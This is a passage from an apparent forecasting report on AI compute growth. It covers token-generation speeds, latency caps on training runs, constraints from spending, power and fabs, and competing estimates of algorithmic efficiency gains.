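Some chip designers avoid much of the wait by keeping the model in on-chip memory. Cerebras's WSE-3 processor covers a whole silicon wafer and has 44 GB of on-chip memory. Storing Kimi K2.6's parameters alone, which take up 500 GB, would require 12 wafers. At roughly $300 per GB for on-chip memory and $32 per GB for HBM, 500 GB would cost $150,000 on-chip and $16,000 in HBM. According to a Cerebras announcement cited by IntuitionLabs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can produce up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware.

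Ordinary services are much slower. In spring 2026, Epoch AI found speeds of 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, about 35 for Kimi K2.6, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These were spot checks, and Epoch AI notes that the speeds vary substantially over time, so they aren't enough to estimate a growth rate.

Even a long record would be hard to extrapolate, because the operator chooses the speed. SemiAnalysis measured this choice on GB300 chips running GLM 5.3, a model with 744 billion parameters:

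| Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 15,727 | $0.04 |
| 213 | 10,166 | $0.06 |
| 274 | 3,637 | $0.18 |

An operator can make the service 1.8 times as fast without new hardware, but each token then costs 4.5 times as much. Operators can use better hardware to give faster answers, serve more users or run larger models. If chips stay scarce, most will probably choose more users or larger models. Speed comparisons are more informative at equal load, where NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin gives each user 3 to 5 times the GB300's speed.

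Agents benefit more from faster generation than human readers do, since few people read faster than about 10 tokens a second. An agent that has to write 10 million tokens in sequence needs 2.3 days at 50 tokens a second and under 4 hours at 750. But agents also wait for the tools they use. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark that times the model and its tools separately. If tools take up half of a job's time, generating text instantly would only halve the total.

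### The latency limit on training

Training steps also have to happen in sequence. At each step the model processes a batch of text, and the training program then adjusts the parameters. The next step needs the adjusted parameters, so extra chips can't run it early and can only process a bigger batch. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, adding text to a batch hardly improves the adjustment, so a larger training run needs more steps.

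Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that these delays would cap training runs at roughly 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP with present methods. A simplified calculation shows where numbers of this size come from. Suppose a model has 200 layers, each layer needs four exchanges between chips per training step, and an exchange takes at least 10 millionths of a second:

time per step = 200 × 4 × 0.00001 = 0.008 seconds

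steps in 100 days = 8.64 million seconds ÷ 0.008 = 1.08 billion

With batches of 4 million tokens, the run can process at most 4.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a model should have one parameter for every 20 training tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

training compute = 6 × (2.2 × 10¹⁴) × (4.3 × 10¹⁵) = about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP

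With batches of 16 million tokens, the cap is about 9 × 10³¹. It rises 16-fold for a fourfold larger batch because the model grows along with the amount of text. In general:

cap ∝ (length of run × batch size ÷ time per step)²

Halving the delay per exchange or doubling the length of the run would therefore quadruple the cap. Doubling the number of layers would cut it to a quarter. These assumptions are uncertain enough that the cap could easily be ten times higher or lower.

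The largest known training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, runs would reach the bottom of Epoch AI's range around the end of 2030 and the top in 2033. Shortages of money and power may well slow growth before then, so the limit is unlikely to affect a forecast for 2030. It matters a great deal for 2040, because any forecast that extends the training trend past 10³² FLOP would need to explain how developers could get around the limit.

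Larger batches look like the most promising way to raise the cap, since some experiments suggest that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text. This would require no new hardware. Faster links and switches would also help, as would wider models with fewer layers. Developers can also train several copies of a model separately and merge them periodically. This reduces communication between sites, but each copy must still be trained one step at a time.

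In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Developers can run huge numbers of attempts in parallel, so each update can use far more computing, but each attempt still takes time. If an attempt is a million tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens a second, it takes 2.8 hours, and 1,000 updates in sequence take 116 days. Developers can shorten this by starting new attempts before the latest update is ready, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version. For long tasks, the model's writing speed may limit training more than the delay between chips does.

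### Projecting the three speeds

Operations per second are the easiest to project. Chip makers have already announced most of the products that will be running in 2030, so a forecast for a given number of chips should be accurate to within a factor of two or three. The range for 2040 is much wider because transistor density and energy efficiency are growing slowly, but those physical limits also set an upper bound.

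Forecasters can also project total tokens per second to 2030 if they fix the model and the context length. From the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, output would grow about 120-fold at 2.6-fold a year (the recent rate for arithmetic), about 450-fold at Epoch AI's 3.4-fold a year, and about 2,000-fold at the index's 4.6-fold a year. An increase of 100-fold to 500-fold is reasonable if chip shipments keep growing quickly, with some chance of a larger increase for agents. Without a fixed context length, the 40-fold difference between short and long prompts matters more than the choice of growth rate.

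A forecast should also include how long users will wait. Nexithon Technologies recommends measuring goodput, the number of requests per second that a system finishes within set time limits. Goodput can fall while total output rises, because an overloaded system keeps producing tokens that arrive too late.

Extending Epoch AI's 3.4-fold growth to 2040 gives a 90-million-fold increase, which is not a serious forecast. A better method is to multiply the expected number of memory stacks by the speed of each. In KAIST's roadmap, that speed rises 32-fold by 2038, but the roadmap is too uncertain to give much confidence in the result.

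Speed per user is the hardest to project. Premium services that write more than 1,000 tokens a second are likely by 2030, because 750 is already possible. Ordinary services could write 50 to 200, depending on what operators decide to charge for. The only estimate for 2040 is a rough upper limit. If engineers cut each exchange between chips from 40 millionths of a second to 1 millionth, a 60-layer model could take about 8,000 steps a second, 40 times today's limit of 200. Memory would also have to become 40 times faster, and developers would have to avoid adding layers.

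## Allowing for money, power and factory capacity

Total computing depends on how much buyers spend as well as on price-performance. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that growth came from bigger budgets, which can't keep multiplying for long. If spending growth dropped to 5% a year in 2030, yearly purchases of computing would rise about 90-fold by 2040, instead of the 9,500-fold that growth of 2.5 times a year would produce.

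### Better chips and bigger budgets

Dividing out the improvement in chips leaves the growth in spending:

growth in computing bought ÷ growth in price-performance = growth in spending

2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.68

A direct count gives a similar result. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $120 billion of chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a 1.6-fold rise. The capital spending of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has also grown about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

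The 2.5 figure may already be too high. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing since 2024. Those signs are not statistically significant, and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips reach buyers in large numbers.

Total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If it grew 1.68-fold a year, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, about an eighth of the $60 trillion that the world's workers earn in a year. By 2040 it would be $1,400 trillion, more than ten times current world output.

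If spending instead grows 5% a year after 2030, roughly as fast as a healthy world economy, purchases of computing would grow 1.56-fold a year (1.49 × 1.05), doubling every 19 months instead of every 9. Growth in the installed total would slow more gradually. If owners kept all their chips, the total would grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.8-fold in the second.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

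In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest run at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so six more years of growth would lead to 2 × 10²⁹. The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts (GW), spread over several sites |
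| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Larger models can use larger batches |

They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible, with power the first constraint and chips the second.

For power, the researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, shorter number formats to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

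They expected US data centers to have about 90 GW of power by 2030, with other uses taking 60 GW. If the best-supplied company got a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have 8 GW, just enough.

Data was the most uncertain limit. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web had about 500 trillion. Using 30 times as much text to train a model with 30 times as many parameters would take 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Going further would require images and video, or text that models generate themselves. For example, according to Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030*, DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on trillions of tokens generated from only tens of millions of tokens of human-provided data.

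### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Growth matched or beat the 2024 path through 2025. Fourfold annual growth would have taken the largest training run to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that year, and Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030 would now require growth of 3.3 times a year. Developers disclose too little about their latest models to show whether growth kept up in 2026.

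Companies are acquiring chips and power faster than the 2024 analysis assumed. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, its total would pass 20 million in late 2027, although it also needs chips to serve users. Its data centers had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027.

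Power takes a long time to arrange but costs little compared with chips. In the 2024 analysis, a gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s using that kilowatt cost about $17,000. But a new transmission line takes about ten years, and the average wait to connect a power plant to the US grid had reached five years. Data center builders can avoid some of this delay by generating their own electricity. Wallstreetcn (2026) reports that the founder of SemiAnalysis thinks the power problem can be solved for this reason, and expects chipmaking equipment to be the ultimate limit after 2028.

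Chip factories have much less spare capacity than they did in 2024, when a year's production of H100s would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant process. The main bottlenecks then were high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity that year, to about 34,000 wafers a month, and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. By 2026 its most advanced factories were running at full capacity, according to *Silicon ceiling*, an analysis of about 50 hardware suppliers. The hyperscalers had tripled their capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion, but the suppliers had raised theirs by only 50%. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so one begun in 2027 would add little to chip supply before 2030.

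The memory shortage also limits chip production. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion rise in spending on AI chip components from 2024 to 2025.

The most advanced factories also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML makes fewer than 100 a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes about 700 machines by 2031 and calculates that half their capacity could produce enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to draw 390 to 430 GW. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data center demand could reach 156 GW by 2030. If both figures are roughly right, a shortage of EUV machines is unlikely to stop growth before 2030, though memory or packaging shortages still could.

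### Whether lenders will keep paying

The hyperscalers can fund little more growth from their own earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that the combined capital spending of five of them would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, selling shares or drawing down savings.

So far lenders have been willing to finance AI chips and data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding data centers and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its yearly revenue was under $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPUs and about $15.2 billion for five data center sites. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, guarantees most of the chip debt. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, while $4.5 billion without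 the guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But if demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom could lose sales and owe lenders money under its guarantees at the same time, just when the next project needed its backing.

The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. NVIDIA's chief executive has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and the article puts the investment needed by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion. That averages $1.4 trillion a year over five years, only about 40% above the 2026 rate. The forecast therefore implies that spending will soon stop growing 1.7-fold a year.

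### Do bigger projects take longer?

Spending could also slow because larger projects take longer to finish. Using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait at each level of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
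| Build a very large data center and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The wait grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in computing. At the time, OpenAI used more than $15 billion worth of computing, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI adjusts for longer waits and estimates about 2035.

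Much of that delay depends on how investors behave. A $1 trillion project is 1.8 factors of ten larger than a $15 billion one, so the final project would take only about 1.8 years longer. The delay reaches five years because each expansion adds its own extra wait. In this argument, investors want to see what one project earns before they pay for another ten times as large. If they fund the next project before the last one is finished, much of the delay disappears. Epoch AI is also unsure how large the effect is. Later in the same article, its main estimate is eight months per tenfold increase, and it considers four months plausible.

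So far, data centers have not been delayed as predicted. In its lead-time article, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than the current estimate. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. That trend would reach about 4.6 million in January 2028, so Hyperion would be only slightly behind it. Lenders also arranged much of Anthropic's debt before its revenue surged. The argument for delay fits chip factories better, because their owners are expanding cautiously and each new factory takes years. A trillion-dollar cluster therefore seems more likely in the early 2030s than in 2035, provided that factories can supply it.

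### What happens when spending stops multiplying

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. Nesov estimates that this is a 150-fold increase in speed over four years, mostly from buying more and better chips at rising cost. Once budgets level off, growth would come only from better chips, and progress that took six years would take 20 to 25.

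The growth rates above support this estimate. Training compute rises tenfold in 1.4 years if it grows fivefold a year, while the same increase takes 5.1 years at 1.56-fold annual growth, or 3.6 times as long.

Developers can delay the slowdown by using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of installed AI computing while it was running. If runs grew fivefold a year and the installed total grew 2.3-fold, one run would need every AI chip in the world in just under five years. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, so they can also increase their share, but not for long. If their combined share grew by a third each year, it would rise from 20% to more than 80% within five years.

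AI revenue could also keep budgets growing. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's yearly revenue rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in twelve months. Anthropic's passed $47 billion in May 2026. Together these are less than a tenth of AI capital spending, although much of that spending serves other customers. If AI systems could do a large part of the world's paid work, investing several trillion dollars a year would make sense, and the slowdown might not come around 2030. Anyone who forecasts that the present trend will continue through the 2030s is therefore also forecasting that AI will transform the economy.

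Slower growth in computing power would not stop AI progress. Epoch AI points out that companies can still add chips on a flat budget, buy better ones, and use existing chips to develop new models.

### How slower spending could affect the chips

The calculation so far assumes that price-performance grows 49% a year regardless of spending. But chipmakers pay for research out of revenue, and each generation of chips has needed more research than the last. If revenue levels off, research budgets probably will too. Manufacturers would also gain production experience more slowly, so under Wright's law costs would fall more slowly.

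Applying the equal split between production and time found in the wartime data gives a rough estimate of the second effect, with constant-dollar spending as a proxy for production. If spending growth falls from 68% to 5% in 2030, the logarithm of cumulative production grows about a third as fast over the next decade, and price-performance growth drops from 49% to about 31% a year.

The table shows yearly purchases of computing as multiples of the 2025 level. In the third row, spending growth slows early, and spending reaches about $3 trillion in 2030.

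| Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year throughout | 49% | 98 | 930,000 |
| 1.7-fold until 2030, then 5% | 49% | 98 | 8,600 |
| 1.7-fold until 2027, 20% until 2030, then 5% | 49% | 36 | 3,100 |
| 1.7-fold until 2030, then 5% | 49% until 2030, then 31% | 98 | 2,400 |

The feedback may be weaker or later than this. NVIDIA's revenue from data center computing rose from $11.3 billion to $102.3 billion in two fiscal years, according to Epoch AI. Price-performance did not visibly improve faster as a result, so progress may not slow promptly when spending levels off. New manufacturing processes take years to develop, so research from the boom could still be producing improvements in the mid-2030s. If NVIDIA's profit margin shrank, falling prices could also hide a slowdown in the technology for several years.

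Even so, the feedback makes the 410-fold median for price-performance by 2040 harder to defend. The last row of the table implies a gain of about 110-fold, closer to the 60-fold gain suggested by physical limits. With a 60-fold gain and the same projected growth in spending, buyers would purchase about 1,300 times as much computing in 2040 as in 2025.

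## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

Central estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The lowest come from experiments that retrain old methods, and the highest come from comparisons of released models, partly because those comparisons also include gains from better data and from copying larger models. For training a leading model, 2-fold to 10-fold a year is a reasonable range. The price of matching an existing model has fallen faster, by about 13-fold a year on one set of tests.

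### The gain as a function of compute

The compute-equivalent gain is easiest to think of as one number, but Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f, whose value can change with the amount of compute C. For an old method A and a new method B:

performance of A with compute C = performance of B with compute C ÷ f(C)

"Method" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the model's design and how compute is split between model size and training text. A claim that B is three times as efficient gives the value of f at one budget and applies to other budgets only if f is constant. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, a constant gain shifts the whole curve sideways. If B's curve is also steeper, the gap between the curves widens as compute grows.

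If A levels off below the performance that B reaches, f is undefined, because no amount of compute will let A match B.

### Matching an old model with less compute

The most direct method is to pick a past achievement and find the least compute that later algorithms need to reproduce it. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, doubling about every 15 months.

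In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher applied the same idea to language models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The training compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median, and 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

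Lines like these often rest on a handful of models, so one odd pair can produce an absurd rate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. Taking the median of many lines reduces the effect of such cases, but the training compute figures for most models are themselves estimates made by outsiders.

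Comparing models released further apart gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the way MMLU scores rise with compute to calculate a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

### Fitting a model to many released systems

A statistical fit uses all the available systems instead of only the record-setters. In 2024 Ho and co-authors modelled how the performance of hundreds of language models depended on size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. They put the total reduction from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, which averages closer to 2.5-fold a year.

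The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this could badly bias the result. Suppose researchers publish small models mainly when a clever method has made them unusually good. Small models then perform better than their compute alone would explain, so the fit understates the value of compute and overstates progress over time. Whitfill estimated that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce it from 2.8-fold a year to about 12% a year. The fit could also understate progress over time, if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods.

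Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduced this problem by measuring the value of compute separately. They first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within one family, such as Meta's LLaMA, whose members share the same methods and data. Any rise in b over time then converts into a saving of compute:

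gain per year = e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k) = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6

The weak point is k, which comes from three families of four models each. The first LLaMA family implies a 5-fold gain per year, LLaMA 2 implies 4-fold, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold, and the total range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much. They also assumed that k never changes, which rules out methods that make extra compute more valuable.

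After reviewing these studies, Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This includes gains from post-training, the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. The guess is higher than most of the fitted rates, which capture post-training poorly because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it.

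### Retraining old methods

Researchers can avoid guessing about other people's models by running experiments. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverted one component at a time to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the simple operation applied between layers) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by 1.44. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that rescales numbers inside the model. Different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters, changed the result by less than 5%.

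The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, along with the gain from switching from the older LSTM design, gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at that scale. For the changes made after 2017 alone, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed, because an old part may work especially badly in an otherwise modern model if it doesn't suit the parts around it.

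Some improvements were too hard to test in small models, so the researchers took rough figures from other papers. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the parameters for each token, contribute a factor of about 2, better data about 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6. Including these brings the total to 76-fold, which leaves a 290-fold gap to the 22,000-fold estimate.

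### Why the transformer's advantage grows

Scale-dependent improvements could fill most of that gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss, as an estimate of the unpredictability of text that no model can remove:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

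The Transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. To find the gain, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute the Transformer needs:

f(C) = C^0.28 ÷ 4,175

where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the gain.

| LSTM's compute, in FLOP | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
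| 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 93 |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²² | 3,200 |

Every row compares the same two methods, the LSTM and the Transformer. Even "the gain at 10²² FLOP" is ambiguous, because it is 340 if the LSTM has that budget and 3,200 if the Transformer does. All of these figures are approximate because the exponents are rounded.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, or by a factor of 3.2 each for the same increase in compute. The mistake wasted little compute in small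 models but more in large ones. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and by a factor of about 46 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

At the 2023 budget, their reconstruction of the gain since 2012 is:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better split) × 2.6 (everything else) = about 3,360

Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to compare their contributions on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer and the better split account for 88% of the total. The reconstructed gain averages 2.1-fold a year and is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold estimate. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be just 20-fold, less than Moore's law would give in ten years.

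The large figures depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that anchor, the range is 17-fold to 2.2-million-fold. The Transformer and the better split still account for most of the gain in these tests, so that finding is more robust than the total.

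The comparison is also unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and almost nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. Better LSTM tuning might narrow the gap.

Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. If a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute and never changed the method, its efficiency gain over LSTMs would grow 63% a year, but its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of 2, which counts as zero progress. Someone using a statistical fit to released models could mistake the 63% for the effect of new ideas, when all of it came from using one old idea at a larger scale.

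### A contest that holds the data fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Every record comes with its code and training log, so the contest is a rare documented history of algorithmic progress. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* combined these records with the cost of earlier GPT-2 models and found that, at a fixed model size and with the same data, training became about 1.6 times as efficient each year from 2019 to 2026.

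Almost all of the contest's gains came from doing fewer operations, so counting FLOP captures nearly all of the improvement. Running the same operations faster contributed only a factor of 1.1, though the starting code was already well optimized.

The contest has biases in both directions. It fixes the model size, so it can't capture gains that grow with scale, such as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. But contestants can also use tricks that work only at this scale, and the contest's founder has said that some of the winning ideas probably won't carry over to larger models. When contestants tried the improvements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, the gains were only slightly smaller.

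### Better data or better algorithms

The rates measured in experiments are hard to reconcile with the higher ones. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, the later model's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests that much of the difference comes from data. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text and material written by other models, often aimed at the skills they want. The leading companies spend billions of dollars on this work, which suggests that it helps.

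The measured benefit of better training data depends on the test. A study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, though the researchers who ran it claim a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. The OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, using under 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, compared with about 100 billion tokens for GPT-2. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that GPT-2 reread a small dataset many times, and that fresh text of the same quality would also have helped. They estimate that better quality alone gave a 2- to 4-fold gain over the period.

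That estimate is for general language ability. Data aimed at a particular skill can probably improve that skill much more, and Gundlach himself finds the case for data stronger on specialized tests such as advanced mathematics. This may explain part of the gap between the experiments, which measure loss on ordinary text, and the fits to released models, which use benchmark scores.

A cheap modern copy of GPT-2 shows how the causes might add up. OpenAI's 2019 training run cost about $43,000, and Karpathy's nanochat matches the model on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers this rough split:

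6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (code tuned to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

On these figures, algorithms and data together improved 40-fold, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. The split between hardware and these other gains is a guess, and the hardware factor could be higher. Gundlach estimates that the cost of computation fell 11-fold from 2019 to 2024 alone, which would leave a smaller gain for algorithms and data.

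Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time, and adding more chips lowers this to 40% because the chips have to wait for one another. Engineers who bring it back up to 60% have done valuable work, but a forecast that multiplies the number of chips by a constant 60% already includes that gain. The same applies to shorter number formats, which a chip forecast may already include. Byrnes suspects that such double counting explains a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithms improve about 4-fold a year. Over seven years, that would be a 16,000-fold improvement.

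Combining the separate gains gives a rate between the extremes. Gundlach raises the speedrun's rate from 1.6-fold a year to about 2.2-fold by including better data and better use of it. Post-training adds further gains, and Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. If those gains took three years, they multiplied the annual rate by about 2.2, for a total of nearly 5-fold a year. This estimate is crude because it combines results from different tests and scales, but it suggests that Ho's 10-fold a year is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

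### The falling price of a fixed score

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, so several researchers have tracked the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. This measures how efficiently models run, not how efficiently they are trained, and prices can also fall because of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins rather than better algorithms.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They calculated the full cost of running three benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price. They then fitted the logarithm of cost to the model's score and the date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. To reduce the effect of profit margins, they repeated the fit for open models, which sell at close to cost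 because any company can run them. Finally, they adjusted for a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs.

| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times a year | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | too few models | – |

The result is a gain of about 3-fold a year from algorithms, broadly defined to include better data. Using the newer estimate that chip price-performance grows 49% a year would barely change this rate. The choice of models matters far more. Across all open models, including poor-value ones, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year before adjusting for hardware. The 3-fold rate therefore applies to buyers who always switch to the best-value model.

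In a later study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that costs fell faster. They measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, which compounds to 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, dates the main trend from 2023.

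The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest right after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin. Removing the growth in chip price-performance would lower the 13-fold average to about 9-fold, which would still include the effect of shrinking margins.

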